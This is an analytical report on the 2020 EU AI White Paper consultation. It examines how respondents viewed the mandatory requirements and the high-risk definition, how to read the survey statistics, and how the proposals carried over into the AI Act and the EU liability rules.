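# Responses to the 2020 EU AI White Paper consultation on mandatory requirements and high-risk scope

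## What the Commission proposed, whom it heard and how it counted

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* set out how the European Union might regulate AI. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts its laws and uses white papers to try out ideas before it writes a bill. It published this one on 19 February 2020 and opened a public consultation the same day. In April 2021 it proposed a law, which the EU adopted in 2024 as the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

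The Commission wanted to speed up the uptake of AI and deal with the risks of certain uses, excluding military ones. European rules on data protection, equal treatment, product safety and liability already applied whether or not a product contained AI. The Commission argued that these rules were hard to enforce when nobody could reconstruct how a system reached a decision, and that they had gaps. For example, EU safety law generally covered products but not services. It also concentrated on the risks present when a product first goes on the market, although software keeps changing through updates and further learning.

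The Commission also feared that national rules would diverge and make it harder to sell the same system across the EU. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had already called for a five-level scheme running from no regulation to a complete ban, Denmark had launched a prototype "data ethics seal", and Malta had a voluntary certification system.

### The proposed regime

High-risk AI would have to meet binding requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Systems would be checked against these requirements before they were sold or used (a "conformity assessment" in EU product law), and public authorities would keep checking them afterwards ("market surveillance"). Providers of other AI could choose to meet similar requirements and receive a quality label. Existing law would continue to apply to all AI.

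The Commission was more committed to some proposals than to others. It considered a prior assessment necessary "at this stage" but called the label only an option. Respondents had only an outline to comment on, with no draft articles.

Most of the scheme depended on the definition of "high-risk". The White Paper proposed two criteria, and an application had to meet both to count as high-risk.

The first criterion is that the application operates in a sector whose typical activities can be expected to pose significant risks. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and legislators would review the list periodically. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security.

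Under the second criterion, an application in a listed sector must also be used "in such a manner that significant risks are likely to arise". The Commission suggested judging the risk by the impact on the people or companies affected. Its examples were uses with legal or similarly significant effects on someone's rights, uses that pose a risk of injury, death or significant damage, and uses whose effects people cannot reasonably avoid.

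The White Paper illustrates the test with a hospital. Healthcare may well belong on the list of sectors, in which case all hospital AI meets the first criterion. But a flaw in the appointment scheduling system will not normally do enough harm to justify legislation, so that system fails the second criterion and is not subject to the requirements. An error in diagnostic software can injure a patient, so that software would presumably meet both criteria.

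A test of this kind misses dangerous uses in unlisted sectors, and the Commission proposed exceptions for some of them. AI used for recruitment or in situations that affect workers' rights would count as high-risk in every sector, as would remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance in a public space by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database). The Commission also classed "other intrusive surveillance technologies" as high-risk and left open the possibility of adding other uses that affect consumer rights.

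In 2020 it was hard to tell how far the high-risk definition would reach, because the White Paper gave examples of sectors but not the full list. Finance was not among the examples, yet the Commission used a system that rejects credit-card applications to illustrate how humans might oversee high-risk AI. Respondents therefore had to judge the definition before anyone knew which systems it would cover.

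### The questionnaire and the people who answered it

The White Paper gave 19 May 2020 as the consultation's closing date. The Commission later moved it to 14 June, as the Dublin think tank IIEA noted in *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper* (2020).

The main way to respond was an online questionnaire, available in all official EU languages. The copy from ACT (2020), a trade association for app developers, has three sections. Section 1 covered measures to support AI in the economy and public administration. Section 2 covered the options for regulation, including everything on high-risk AI. Section 3 covered safety and liability, the subject of a separate report the Commission had published alongside the White Paper.

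Most of the questions were closed, asking respondents to pick an option or rate a measure. Text boxes allowed comments of up to 500 characters, or roughly eighty words, which left little room for a legal argument. Those with more to say could attach a position paper in any form. Few fields were compulsory, and the form completed by AmCham EU (2020), which represents American companies in Europe, marks them with a star. Respondents could therefore answer the questions on regulation and skip those on research funding, or the reverse.

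In its July 2020 summary report, the Commission counted 1,215 replies to the questionnaire. A slide presentation by a Commission official gives the same total (Scalzo, 2021). The replies break down as follows, with percentages calculated from the counts.

| Group | Replies | Share of all replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens | 406 | 33% |
| Business | 352 | 29% |
| Civil society | 160 | 13% |
| Academic | 152 | 13% |
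| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
| Others | 72 | 6% |

The Commission also received more than 450 position papers, over 50 of them without a questionnaire. Some accounts give a larger total because they include these standalone papers. *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), from the electronics industry association AENEAS, puts the replies at over 1,250. The questionnaire results cover at most 1,215 responses, since they exclude those who sent only a paper.

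### Reading the percentages

Each percentage from the questionnaire is a share of the respondents who answered that question, so the base changes from one question to the next. If 900 respondents answer a question and 450 choose "yes", the reported figure is 50%, but those 450 are only 37% of the 1,215 who replied to the consultation. Those who skipped the question may have had no view, had no time or disliked all the options, and the percentage doesn't show which. The mix of groups can also change. If citizens tend to skip a technical question about conformity assessment, businesses make up a larger share of the answers than the table above shows.

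The respondents also chose themselves. The Commission invited everyone and drew no sample. The 406 citizens had heard about a consultation on AI policy and cared enough to fill in a long form, so they are probably better informed and more opinionated than their neighbours. The same goes for the 352 business replies. The figures have no margin of error, because that would require random selection. They describe only the participants and cannot replace a poll of the European public or of European companies. Wahl (2020) notes in *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper* that contributions came from all over the world, so not all the participants were European.

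Every reply counts equally, so an overall percentage also depends on how many replies each group sent. A trade association with hundreds of members counts the same as one student. A ten-point rise in support among citizens would raise the overall figure by 3.3 points, while the same rise among public authorities would raise it by 0.6.

A made-up example shows how much the mix of respondents can affect the total. Suppose everyone answers a question, 70% of citizens and 30% of businesses favour some measure, and the remaining groups split evenly. With the actual group sizes, 51% of all respondents are in favour. If there were twice as many citizens, and opinion within each group stayed the same, the total would rise to 56%. If there were twice as many businesses instead, it would fall to 46%, and the measure would lose its majority.

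Lopsided results are more reliable evidence of what the large groups thought. Suppose all 1,215 respondents answered a question and 90% agreed. Even if all the dissenters were businesses, about two-thirds of businesses would still have agreed. But there would be about 120 dissenters, more than the total number of public authorities that responded, so the bodies that would have to enforce the law could all have disagreed. That is unlikely, but it is a reason to look at breakdowns by group wherever they exist.

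### Who reported what

The Commission published its short summary report on 17 July 2020 (SwissCore, *Next steps on the way to trustworthy AI*), about a month after the consultation closed. The report concentrates on quantitative results from the closed questions. Wahl describes its findings as preliminary, with a more detailed analysis to follow.

The Commission's final report, dated November 2020, gives a fuller account of the same consultation. The results page, also titled *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), has the report and the complete feedback available for download, so readers can check any summary against the individual submissions.

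*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is the main source for what respondents wrote in their own words. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, who worked at the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, wrote it for the Commission, which was then preparing its legislative proposal. A notice at the front states that the views are the authors' own.

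Renda and colleagues analysed 6,667 answers to 18 free-text questions, an average of about 370 per question, so only around three in ten respondents wrote anything in a typical box. Those who did were a keener subset of an already self-selected group. Renda and colleagues note that on two questions about enforcement and compliance, part of the count reflects a coordinated response by NGOs. Similar answers may therefore come from organisations that thought the matter through separately, or from a single text that several organisations adopted.

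The study also covers 408 position papers, including submissions from OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce. The Commission counted "more than 450", and the difference seems to come mostly from how the study team sorted the submissions. According to Renda and colleagues, 422 respondents submitted papers, uploading 462 PDF files. The Commission sent the team 13 more papers in the week before its deadline. The team then set aside duplicates, copies of the questionnaire, flyers and academic papers unrelated to the White Paper. It summarised papers that arrived after the deadline but left them out of the totals. Since the Commission counted over 50 standalone papers and the team mentions only 13 additions, some standalone papers are probably missing from the 408.

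The team's analysts filled in one spreadsheet row for each paper. They answered a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, such as whether the paper's overall view of the White Paper was "broadly positive", "broadly negative" or "unclear". They also wrote a summary of at most four sentences and extracted up to three main arguments, leaving out any others. On the multiple-choice questions, they recorded a position only where the paper stated it explicitly, so the counts exclude positions that were only implied.

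Renda and colleagues therefore ask readers to put "at least" before every number. They report that 74 of the 408 papers, or 18%, found the definition of high-risk unclear or in need of improvement. This is a minimum because some of the other 334 papers may have made the same complaint as their fourth point, and it is not evidence that those 334 liked the definition. Counts of papers that did not mention a topic are maximums, so "up to" 344 papers did not explicitly mention the costs of regulation.

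The study's percentages are therefore not directly comparable with those from the questionnaire. Everyone who reached a closed question saw the options and had only to tick one, whereas respondents writing a position paper had to think of a point themselves, consider it worth including and give it enough prominence for an analyst to record it. For an unprompted objection, 18% is a lot. The breakdowns by type of respondent need even more caution, because some of the groups are tiny. For example, the study reports that 25% of trade unions favoured a new EU agency for AI, but notes that too few unions took a position for the percentage to be reliable.

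## Support for new law and for the mandatory requirements

The Commission asked respondents to rate six concerns about AI, including danger to safety, breaches of fundamental rights, discrimination and decisions that nobody can explain. It next asked, before turning to particular duties, whether existing EU law could deal with these concerns and, if not, whether there should be specific new rules for AI. According to the summary report, 42% of those who answered saw a need for new legislation, 33% thought current law might have gaps and 3% considered it sufficient. Another 18% had some other view and 4% had no opinion.

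The 3% probably understates how many respondents were broadly content with existing law. The completed form in AmCham EU's *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the option's exact wording as "Current legislation is fully sufficient". Someone who thought existing law covered nearly everything might have found "fully" too strong and ticked the next option, "Current legislation may have some gaps".

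In its summary report, the Commission described people who ticked that next option as thinking that the law needed modifying. But they had only said that there might be a problem, and had not chosen a remedy. Legislators can close a gap by amending a law, but regulators can sometimes close it with guidance on how the law applies. AmCham EU commented that existing law would often be enough but might need clarification, and that some high-risk applications might need new legislation. On the other hand, a person who sees gaps may well want a new AI law to fill them.

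Seventy-five percent of respondents saw at least a possible shortcoming in existing law, but only 42%, the largest group, clearly asked for new legislation. These respondents did not necessarily want the White Paper's scheme, because someone who wanted only a new law on medical software could have chosen the same option.

Not all of the 18% with other views were opponents. Renda and colleagues sorted the comments on this question. In 47, respondents said that the law had gaps or that the EU needed new legislation. In 39, they called for more research before taking a view, and in 24 they warned against overregulation.

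The European Commission later used the consultation to support its bill. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021) cites the results alongside requests for legislation from the European Parliament and the European Council, which brings together the national leaders. The answers support doing something about the gaps, but they are weaker evidence for a single law covering every sector.

### What the requirements would demand

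The White Paper listed five general requirements for high-risk AI.

Under the training-data requirement, developers would have to use data broad enough to cover the situations in which a system could become dangerous. The data would also have to be representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination, for example by sex or ethnicity.

Under the record-keeping requirement, developers would have to document their data sets, how they chose them, and how they built and tested the system. In some cases, they would also have to keep the data itself. An authority investigating a harmful decision could then check how it was made.

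The information requirement concerned what a system is for, how accurate it should be and under what conditions it works. Organisations would also have to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The questionnaire called all this "Information on the purpose and the nature of AI systems". When estimating the cost, Renda and colleagues assumed a much longer list of information, including what the model optimises for and how much weight it gives to different parameters.

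The requirement for robustness and accuracy meant that a system should behave reliably, produce reproducible results, cope with errors and resist attacks, including attempts to manipulate its data.

Human oversight could take several forms. A person might have to approve a decision, such as refusing someone social security benefits, before it takes effect, or might be able to review it afterwards. In a driverless car, the occupant might have a stop button, or the designers might program the car to stop when visibility is too poor for its sensors.

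The sixth item in the questionnaire was "Clear liability and safety rules". Liability rules determine who pays after an accident, whereas the other requirements are meant to prevent one. The White Paper's list did not include this item. Its sixth entry was special requirements for uses such as remote biometric identification, which the Commission moved to a separate question.

Respondents rated each item from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The summary report gives these shares for the top two ratings:

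| Requirement | Important or very important |
| --- | --- |
| Clear liability and safety rules | 91% |
| Information on purpose and nature | 89% |
| Robustness and accuracy | 89% |
| Human oversight | 85% |
| Quality of training data | 84% |
| Keeping of records and data | 83% |

The order of the six requirements doesn't mean much, particularly at the bottom. If all 1,215 respondents had answered, human oversight and record-keeping would differ by about 24 people. The high shares for all six are a more reliable result.

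### Importance and agreement

The Commission's summary report used the word "agree" to present these ratings, but the consultation had asked how important each requirement was, not whether it should become law. A software company that already tests its products thoroughly may consider accuracy very important and still oppose a legal duty to prove it. The question also assumed a future regulatory framework, so opponents of legislation had no obvious way to answer. They could give low marks to things they valued, rate the topics on their merits, or skip the question.

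The ratings are still some evidence of support for binding rules, because the question called the items "mandatory requirements". Some respondents will have rated the items as binding obligations and others as general ideas, and the totals don't show how many did each.

Record-keeping was rated as important by 83% of respondents, but only 42% wanted new legislation. If the same people answered both questions, at least 41% rated record-keeping as important without choosing new legislation. Most of these people could belong to the 33% who saw possible gaps, and some might accept the duty as an amendment to an existing law. Their answers don't show that they all supported the White Paper's regime.

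The most popular item in the list, "clear liability and safety rules", is probably the worst guide to what respondents wanted, because people could give it a 5 while disagreeing about what the rules should be. Many businesses were wary of strict liability, under which a victim can claim compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. In the position papers that Renda and colleagues analysed, at least seven business associations and large companies considered existing liability rules sufficient, and at least five were sceptical of strict liability or worried about the burden. Consumer representatives wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that companies would have to show they were not responsible.

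Nor did respondents see any costs. They could give all six items the top mark without choosing between them. Renda and colleagues later estimated the cost of the five general requirements for a system worth €170,000:

| Requirement | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |

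The total is about €29,300, or 17% of the system's value. These estimates include work that companies would do anyway. The team allowed for that, and for companies getting better at compliance, and expected costs in 2025 to be about 36% lower. The estimates also depend on rough assumptions, such as human oversight taking a tenth of a data scientist's working time.

### How businesses differed from other organisations

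The summary report's percentages combine all types of respondent. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) used the individual replies to compare organisations. They started with 1,216 contributions and removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. This left 505 organisations: 201 businesses and business associations, 85 academic institutions, 109 NGOs (including consumer organisations) and 110 others, such as trade unions and public authorities.

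The 460 unidentified replies are a large loss to the sample. The Commission counted 406 citizens, of whom the researchers removed 132 by name, so at most 274 of the unidentified replies came from citizens and at least 186 came from other respondents. If organisations with unpopular views were more likely to stay anonymous, the sample would miss some of them.

For each organisation, Tallberg and colleagues averaged the ratings of the six requirements into an index of "regulatory stringency" running from 1 to 5. They then used a regression to predict the index from the type of organisation. Since the model contains no other variables, each prediction is simply the average for that group. The 427 organisations with usable answers produced these results:

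| Type of organisation | Average stringency index |
| --- | --- |
| Business | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.76 |

Every group's average score is above 4, which stands for "important". Businesses scored about a third of a point lower than academics, a statistically significant difference. But the type of organisation explains only about 18% of the variation in the index, so organisations of the same type often disagreed.

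The researchers also ran the regression separately for each requirement. In the table below, the business averages are calculated from their estimates.

| Requirement | Academics | Businesses | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human oversight | 4.60 | 4.05 | −0.55 |
| Training data | 4.58 | 4.12 | −0.46 |
| Records and data | 4.42 | 4.11 | −0.31 |
| Liability and safety rules | 4.67 | 4.36 | −0.31 |
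| Robustness and accuracy | 4.52 | 4.25 | −0.27 |
| Information | 4.49 | 4.26 | −0.23 |

Academics gave human oversight their second-highest score, while businesses gave it their lowest. This may be why it came only fourth in the summary report, although that ranking also includes citizens and respondents from outside the EU. The estimates are too imprecise to say much about the order of neighbouring rows.

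Tallberg and colleagues conclude that businesses favoured laxer regulation. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that a high importance rating expresses a preference for a strict legal requirement. The Commission made the same assumption about the word "agree". The comparison between groups is probably more reliable than the overall level of the scores. If all types of organisation tended to rate the topic instead of the legal duty, all their scores would be too high, but businesses would still score lower. The main risk to this comparison is that businesses and NGOs understood the question differently.

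The result also holds when the researchers exclude organisations in Belgium, where many lobby groups have their offices, or include those from outside the EU. The evidence is weaker for their claim that the gap between businesses and others is wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. The estimate points in that direction, but for the stringency index it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

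### Support and objections in the position papers

The position papers look much less enthusiastic than the questionnaire. Renda and colleagues found that 54% of the 408 papers did not mention the requirements. At least 23% broadly agreed with the White Paper's approach, at least 12% broadly disagreed and 12% took some other position. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The gap exists partly because the total of 408 includes papers that expressed no view. Among the rest, about half agreed and a quarter disagreed, so agreement was still far below 83%. Explicit support for the overall approach is a more demanding test than ticking "important" beside "human oversight". Organisations also tend to write position papers when they want something changed.

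Of the 47 papers with other positions, seven argued that AI needed no new requirements, and another seven asked for extra ones, for example on intellectual property. Six warned that the requirements must not stifle innovation.

At least 31% of business papers broadly agreed with the approach, compared with 22% of academic papers and 21% of those from NGOs. Much of this difference, which appears to be the reverse of what Tallberg and colleagues found, arose because many academics and NGOs did not mention the requirements. Fewer than 40% did, and more than half of those were in favour, while 73% of business associations and 59% of large companies took a position. Businesses also had a reason to welcome some regulation, since a single European law can spare them separate national ones. Companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) still gave this as an advantage of the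 AI Act.

Human oversight received the most mentions (109), followed by training data (97), record-keeping (94), information (78), and robustness and accuracy (66). A mention could be praise or criticism, so the counts measure attention rather than support.

Some respondents argued that human oversight could do harm when a system must react very quickly, for example to avoid an accident, and that people sometimes make an accurate system's results worse. These are good arguments against requiring a person to approve every decision, but weaker ones against oversight in general, because the White Paper also allowed for later review and for limits built in at the design stage.

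Respondents pointed out that no AI system is accurate every time and asked for a comparison with human error rates. They also objected to the reproducibility requirement, because repeating an old result from a system that keeps learning could mean restoring the earlier version, all the data it had learned from and its operating environment. They feared that developers would resort to very basic techniques to comply. The reproducibility objection seems to be the most serious technical one, since some of the systems the Commission wanted to regulate might have been unable to meet the requirement.

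Objections to the information requirement came mainly from companies that sell to other companies. They said their customers usually received enough information already and that wider disclosure could expose trade secrets. A customer with a contract can ask questions before buying, but that doesn't help a job applicant whom the customer's software rejects.

### The requirements in the AI Act

All five general requirements made it into the AI Act:

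| White Paper requirement | AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | Article 10 |
| Record-keeping | Articles 11 and 12 (documentation and automatic logs), 18 and 19 (keeping them) |
| Information | Article 13 (instructions for organisations that use the system), Article 50 (telling people that they are dealing with AI) |
| Human oversight | Article 14 |
| Robustness and accuracy | Article 15, which also covers cybersecurity |

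Legislators also added a duty to run a risk-management system, in Article 9.

The final wording of the AI Act addresses several of the objections, although this doesn't prove that the consultation caused the changes. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and has no general reproducibility requirement. Under Article 14, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required training data to be free of errors and complete, but the adopted text requires this only "to the best extent possible".

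As of December 2026, providers of high-risk AI do not yet have to meet these requirements. Under the original timetable, they would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and a year later to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In 2026 the EU postponed both dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

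The delay did not apply to the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, which took effect on 2 August 2026. It also did not change the main high-risk duties, including data governance and human oversight. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk AI excessive and complains that the delay only gives the EU more time.

### What happened to the liability rules

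Liability, the highest-rated item in the questionnaire, is not among the AI Act's requirements. The Commission planned separate liability rules, which its *Impact Assessment* scheduled for late 2021 or early 2022. It proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

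The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which explicitly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent, a rule that some businesses had opposed. Consumer groups got part of what they wanted. Victims normally still have to prove the defect and its link to the harm, but a court can presume either one when technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult.

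The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software can therefore claim under it, while someone who loses a job offer because of biased recruitment software has to rely on anti-discrimination law and national liability rules.

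## Which AI should count as high-risk, and should the rules stop there?

The number of companies that would have to meet the requirements depended on two further questions. The Commission asked whether new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI (the scope question), and whether respondents agreed with the White Paper's two-criteria definition of high-risk (the definition question). A hospital, for example, might want the rules to cover only high-risk AI but disagree with the Commission's definition of it.

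### Limiting the rules to high-risk AI

According to the summary report, 42.5% of those who answered wanted mandatory requirements limited to high-risk AI, 30.6% did not, 20.5% chose "other" and 6.3% had no opinion. Support for the limit was higher among businesses, at 54.6%. If businesses and other respondents were about equally likely to answer the question, support among everyone else was about 38%.

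Respondents who wanted no new rules could still agree that any new requirements should be limited to high-risk AI, because the question began "If you think that new rules are necessary" and they could treat it as a hypothetical. AmCham EU apparently agreed despite its confidence in existing law. Agreeing was sensible for a sceptical company, since a narrow law would be the least bad form of new law.

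Most of the "no" answers probably came from respondents who wanted wider rules. Eurosmart, an association of digital security companies, seems to have been one of them. It wanted minimum requirements on safety, security and ethics for all AI, with stricter requirements and certification for high-risk uses. But a respondent who opposed new rules even for high-risk AI could also have answered "no".

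Respondents who chose "Other" held quite different views. ACT wrote that its answer depended on the definition, and that nobody yet knew who would decide what was high-risk, or how. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Consultation on the European White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) called for higher requirements for high-risk AI and some minimum standards for low-risk AI. In *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, wanted every use of AI assessed for its effects on fundamental rights, and some uses banned outright.

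The banks and EDRi were in effect asking for rules that go beyond high-risk AI. If all the "no" respondents and about three in five of the "other" respondents wanted the same, support for wider rules equalled support for rules limited to high-risk AI. The multiple-choice answers alone can't show which side was larger.

### Why only 449 people answered on the definition

The summary report gives 59% support for the two-criteria definition, but only 449 of the 1,215 respondents answered that question. About 265 respondents, or 22% of the total, therefore endorsed the definition. The Commission took the low number of answers as a sign that respondents had no clear opinion on what "high-risk" means.

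A more mundane explanation is that the Commission may have shown the definition question only to people who had said yes on scope. Online questionnaires often filter follow-up questions this way. At most 516 people said yes (42.5% of 1,215), or about 490 if 1,150 people answered the scope question. Both figures are fairly close to the 449 who answered the definition question.

Completed forms support this. In the blank questionnaire, the definition question comes straight after the scope question, but it is missing from ACT's completed form. Skipping the question would not explain its absence, because the form still includes text boxes that ACT left empty. The question is also missing from the form submitted by Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital-rights group that wanted to ban high-risk uses and focus any new law on remedies for people affected by other AI.

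The question does appear in AmCham EU's form and in the published answers of Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*. These researchers, from universities in Cambridge, Valencia and Copenhagen, supported limiting the rules to high-risk AI.

| Respondent | Answer on scope | Definition question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AmCham EU | Apparently yes | Present |
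| Belfield and colleagues | Yes, judging by their comments | Present |
| ACT | Other | Missing |
| German Banking Industry Committee | Other | Missing |
| EDRi | Other | Missing |
| Homo Digitalis | Apparently no | Missing |
| Eurosmart | Apparently no | Missing |

All seven cases fit the explanation, but seven is a small number, and the evidence is stronger for "other" than for "no". Eurosmart's document is a retyped copy that also omits the questions about the respondent, so Eurosmart itself could have left out the definition question. The explanation remains unconfirmed until someone checks the complete feedback, which the European Commission offers for download. A single respondent who answered "no" on scope and then answered the definition question would refute it.

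If at most 516 people saw the question, then at least 87% of them (449) answered it, and the Commission was wrong to read the low count as a sign of confusion.

In that case, the 59% would describe only the respondents most favourable to a narrow law, because people who wanted wider rules would have had no chance to vote on the definition. Roughly 184 of those who answered did not endorse the Commission's definition of high-risk AI, though not all of them opposed it. AmCham EU, for example, used the "other" box to support two levels of risk while asking for more attention to context.

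### Objections to the two criteria

In the position papers, respondents complained most often about the definition of high-risk AI. The 74 papers that wanted it clarified or improved came from every type of respondent. Renda and colleagues report that many considered a split into high and low risk too simple. Some thought the definition too broad and others too narrow. At least 19 papers called the two-step approach inadequate, and at least five opposed judging risk by sector. In July 2020, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, also recommended revising the definition, according to Agence Europe.

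The Commission's exceptions for unlisted sectors still left gaps. AlgorithmWatch (2020), a group that studies automated decisions, feared that the Commission's approach would wrongly class some systems as low risk, such as VioGén, which forecasts gender-based violence, and Ghostwriter, which detects exam fraud. The White Paper's examples from the public sector included neither policing nor schools. Belfield and colleagues, who otherwise defended the approach, wanted the Commission to add policing.

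Both businesses and campaigners opposed the sector criterion. EDRi wanted to judge risk by rights and outcomes, while ACT argued that risk depends on what people do with a system's output. In the position papers, at least five business associations and large companies preferred to assess each use in context, even though deleting the sector criterion could only have brought more systems under the rules, since an application had to meet both the sector and use criteria. Presumably they expected the use criterion to become harder to meet in return.

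Two of the three small firms that raised risk assessment favoured the sector approach. Three firms are too few to represent small businesses, but their preference makes sense because a small company can quickly check a list of sectors, while it may need a lawyer for a contextual assessment.

In *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, the Scottish Government objected to the White Paper's use of hospital appointment scheduling as an example of low-risk AI. A patient who needs life-saving treatment could die if the software gives them too low a priority. The objection shows that "appointment scheduling" is too coarse a category, because it covers both a calendar and a program that decides which patients see a doctor first. It doesn't refute the second criterion, since a regulator could decide that such a program creates significant risks.

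The Scottish Government also worried that a developer might have a product assessed in a low-risk sector and later adapt it for a riskier one, perhaps through a software update.

Homo Digitalis preferred a definition from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. That definition also covers situations where a lack of alternatives makes human rights violations particularly likely. Homo Digitalis complained that the White Paper had nothing like this, which is only partly right. The Commission did mention effects that people cannot reasonably avoid, but only for judging uses within listed sectors. Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human-rights organisation, went further in *The European Commission’s White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and proposed treating any application that could significantly interfere with someone's human rights as high-risk.

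### What counts as AI in the first place

The scope of the rules also depended on the definition of "AI", which the White Paper did not state explicitly. Renda and colleagues therefore compared the position papers with a definition by the Commission's expert group. That definition included machine learning and systems built on symbolic rules but did not explicitly include simpler automated decision-making.

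Up to 286 of the 408 papers did not mention the definition of AI. At least 37 considered it too broad, at least 27 considered it too narrow, and only 11 agreed with it. Business respondents mostly found it too broad (at least 24, against five who found it too narrow), while academics and NGOs tended to find it too narrow. One reason for a wider definition is that a simple scoring formula for welfare claims can harm people as much as a neural network can. But it is hard to justify regulating ordinary software as AI by pointing to the special problems of AI, such as decisions that nobody can explain.

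### The case for a narrow test

The Commission wanted companies to be able to tell whether the law applied to them, and to avoid burdening small firms out of proportion to the risk. Developers have to budget for documentation and testing before building a product. If it takes a long assessment to find out whether the law applies, some will do unnecessary work and others will abandon harmless products.

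Belfield and colleagues defended the two criteria. They argued that leaving developers to judge risk case by case would create legal uncertainty, and that starting with high-risk uses would let the EU check that the system worked before extending it. They also wanted to keep the exceptions and periodic reviews, which would deal with some of the gaps.

The argument is strongest for companies outside the listed sectors, which could mostly assume that the requirements did not apply to them. A company in a listed sector still had to decide whether its particular use created "significant risks", the same kind of judgement the critics wanted everyone to make.

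### Other ways of drawing the line

At least six position papers recommended the five levels of Germany's Data Ethics Commission. The levels apply in every sector and depend on how much harm a system could do:

| Level | Potential for harm | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Duties such as transparency, and checks after release |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Approval before use as well |
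| 4 | Serious | Closer control, such as continuous supervision |
| 5 | Untenable | Full or partial ban |

With several risk levels, a borderline decision matters less, because a system just above a line faces only slightly heavier duties than one just below it. But there are four lines to argue about instead of one. The Scottish Government went further, describing risk as a continuum and suggesting that the White Paper's requirements were good principles for any AI, to be applied more strictly as the risk increases.

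Other papers proposed a matrix that combines the severity of possible harm with the amount of human control over the decision. Belfield and colleagues objected to counting human control when deciding whether a use is high-risk. The White Paper would require human oversight because a use is dangerous, and they argued that meeting a requirement does not make the use itself less dangerous. If oversight also moved a system out of the high-risk class, a company could add a human reviewer and escape the rules on data and record-keeping.

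Several respondents wanted to consider the probability of harm, or harm to society as well as to individuals. Belfield and colleagues pointed out that a social-media recommendation system may do little damage with thousands of users but pose a serious risk to society with tens of millions. Taking scale into account would also spare small firms.

Access Now (2020), a digital-rights organisation, rejected a fixed division between high and low risk. It wanted anyone developing or deploying AI to show through a human rights impact assessment that the system did not violate human rights. If the assessment found risks, the safeguards would depend on what they were. If it found none, no safeguards would be needed. Access Now pointed to a loophole in EU data protection law that lets organisations decide for themselves whether their processing is risky enough to need a full assessment. The weakness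 of its proposal is the extra work, since even the maker of a spam filter would have to produce some sort of assessment.

### A hiring tool under the different approaches

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to score applications for shop jobs, and a recruiter sees only the fifty highest-scoring ones. The chain would probably fail the White Paper's sector criterion, because retail was not among the Commission's examples. The tool might meet the second criterion, since losing a job opportunity can seriously affect someone, but it would count as high-risk only because of the exception for recruitment.

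The same chain might also use similar software to decide which customers may pay in instalments. The sector is the same and some customers may suffer real harm, but the only exception that might have covered this use was for consumer rights, and the Commission had not decided whether to include it.

Under the German scale, a regulator would rate the hiring tool without regard to its sector. The regulator might put it at level 3, given the number of applicants and the risk of discrimination, and require approval before use. Level 2 would also be defensible if the chain were small and rejected applicants could easily find similar work elsewhere.

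A matrix of harm and human control would rate a recruitment tool partly by how the recruiter uses it. The tool would get a lower risk rating if the recruiter reads every application and treats the score as one piece of information than if the software rejects applicants without human review. This difference is real, but the rating is easy to manipulate, because a recruiter with three minutes per application may simply follow the score.

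Access Now's approach would require the chain or its supplier to assess the tool before anyone used it, whatever its risk class. Access Now gave recruitment software, in contrast to traffic lights, as an example of a system that greatly affects people's life chances.

### From two criteria to lists of uses

Before proposing the AI Act, the Commission compared mandatory requirements for high-risk AI (option 3 in its impact assessment) with the same requirements for all AI (option 4). Renda and colleagues designed their cost estimates to allow this comparison. The Commission chose option 3+, which added voluntary codes of conduct for other AI. It estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications were high-risk, so option 4 would have covered roughly seven to twenty times as many systems. For many of the additional systems, the requirements would have added costs with little benefit. The Commission's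 choice matched the most common consultation answer on scope, though that answer fell short of a majority.

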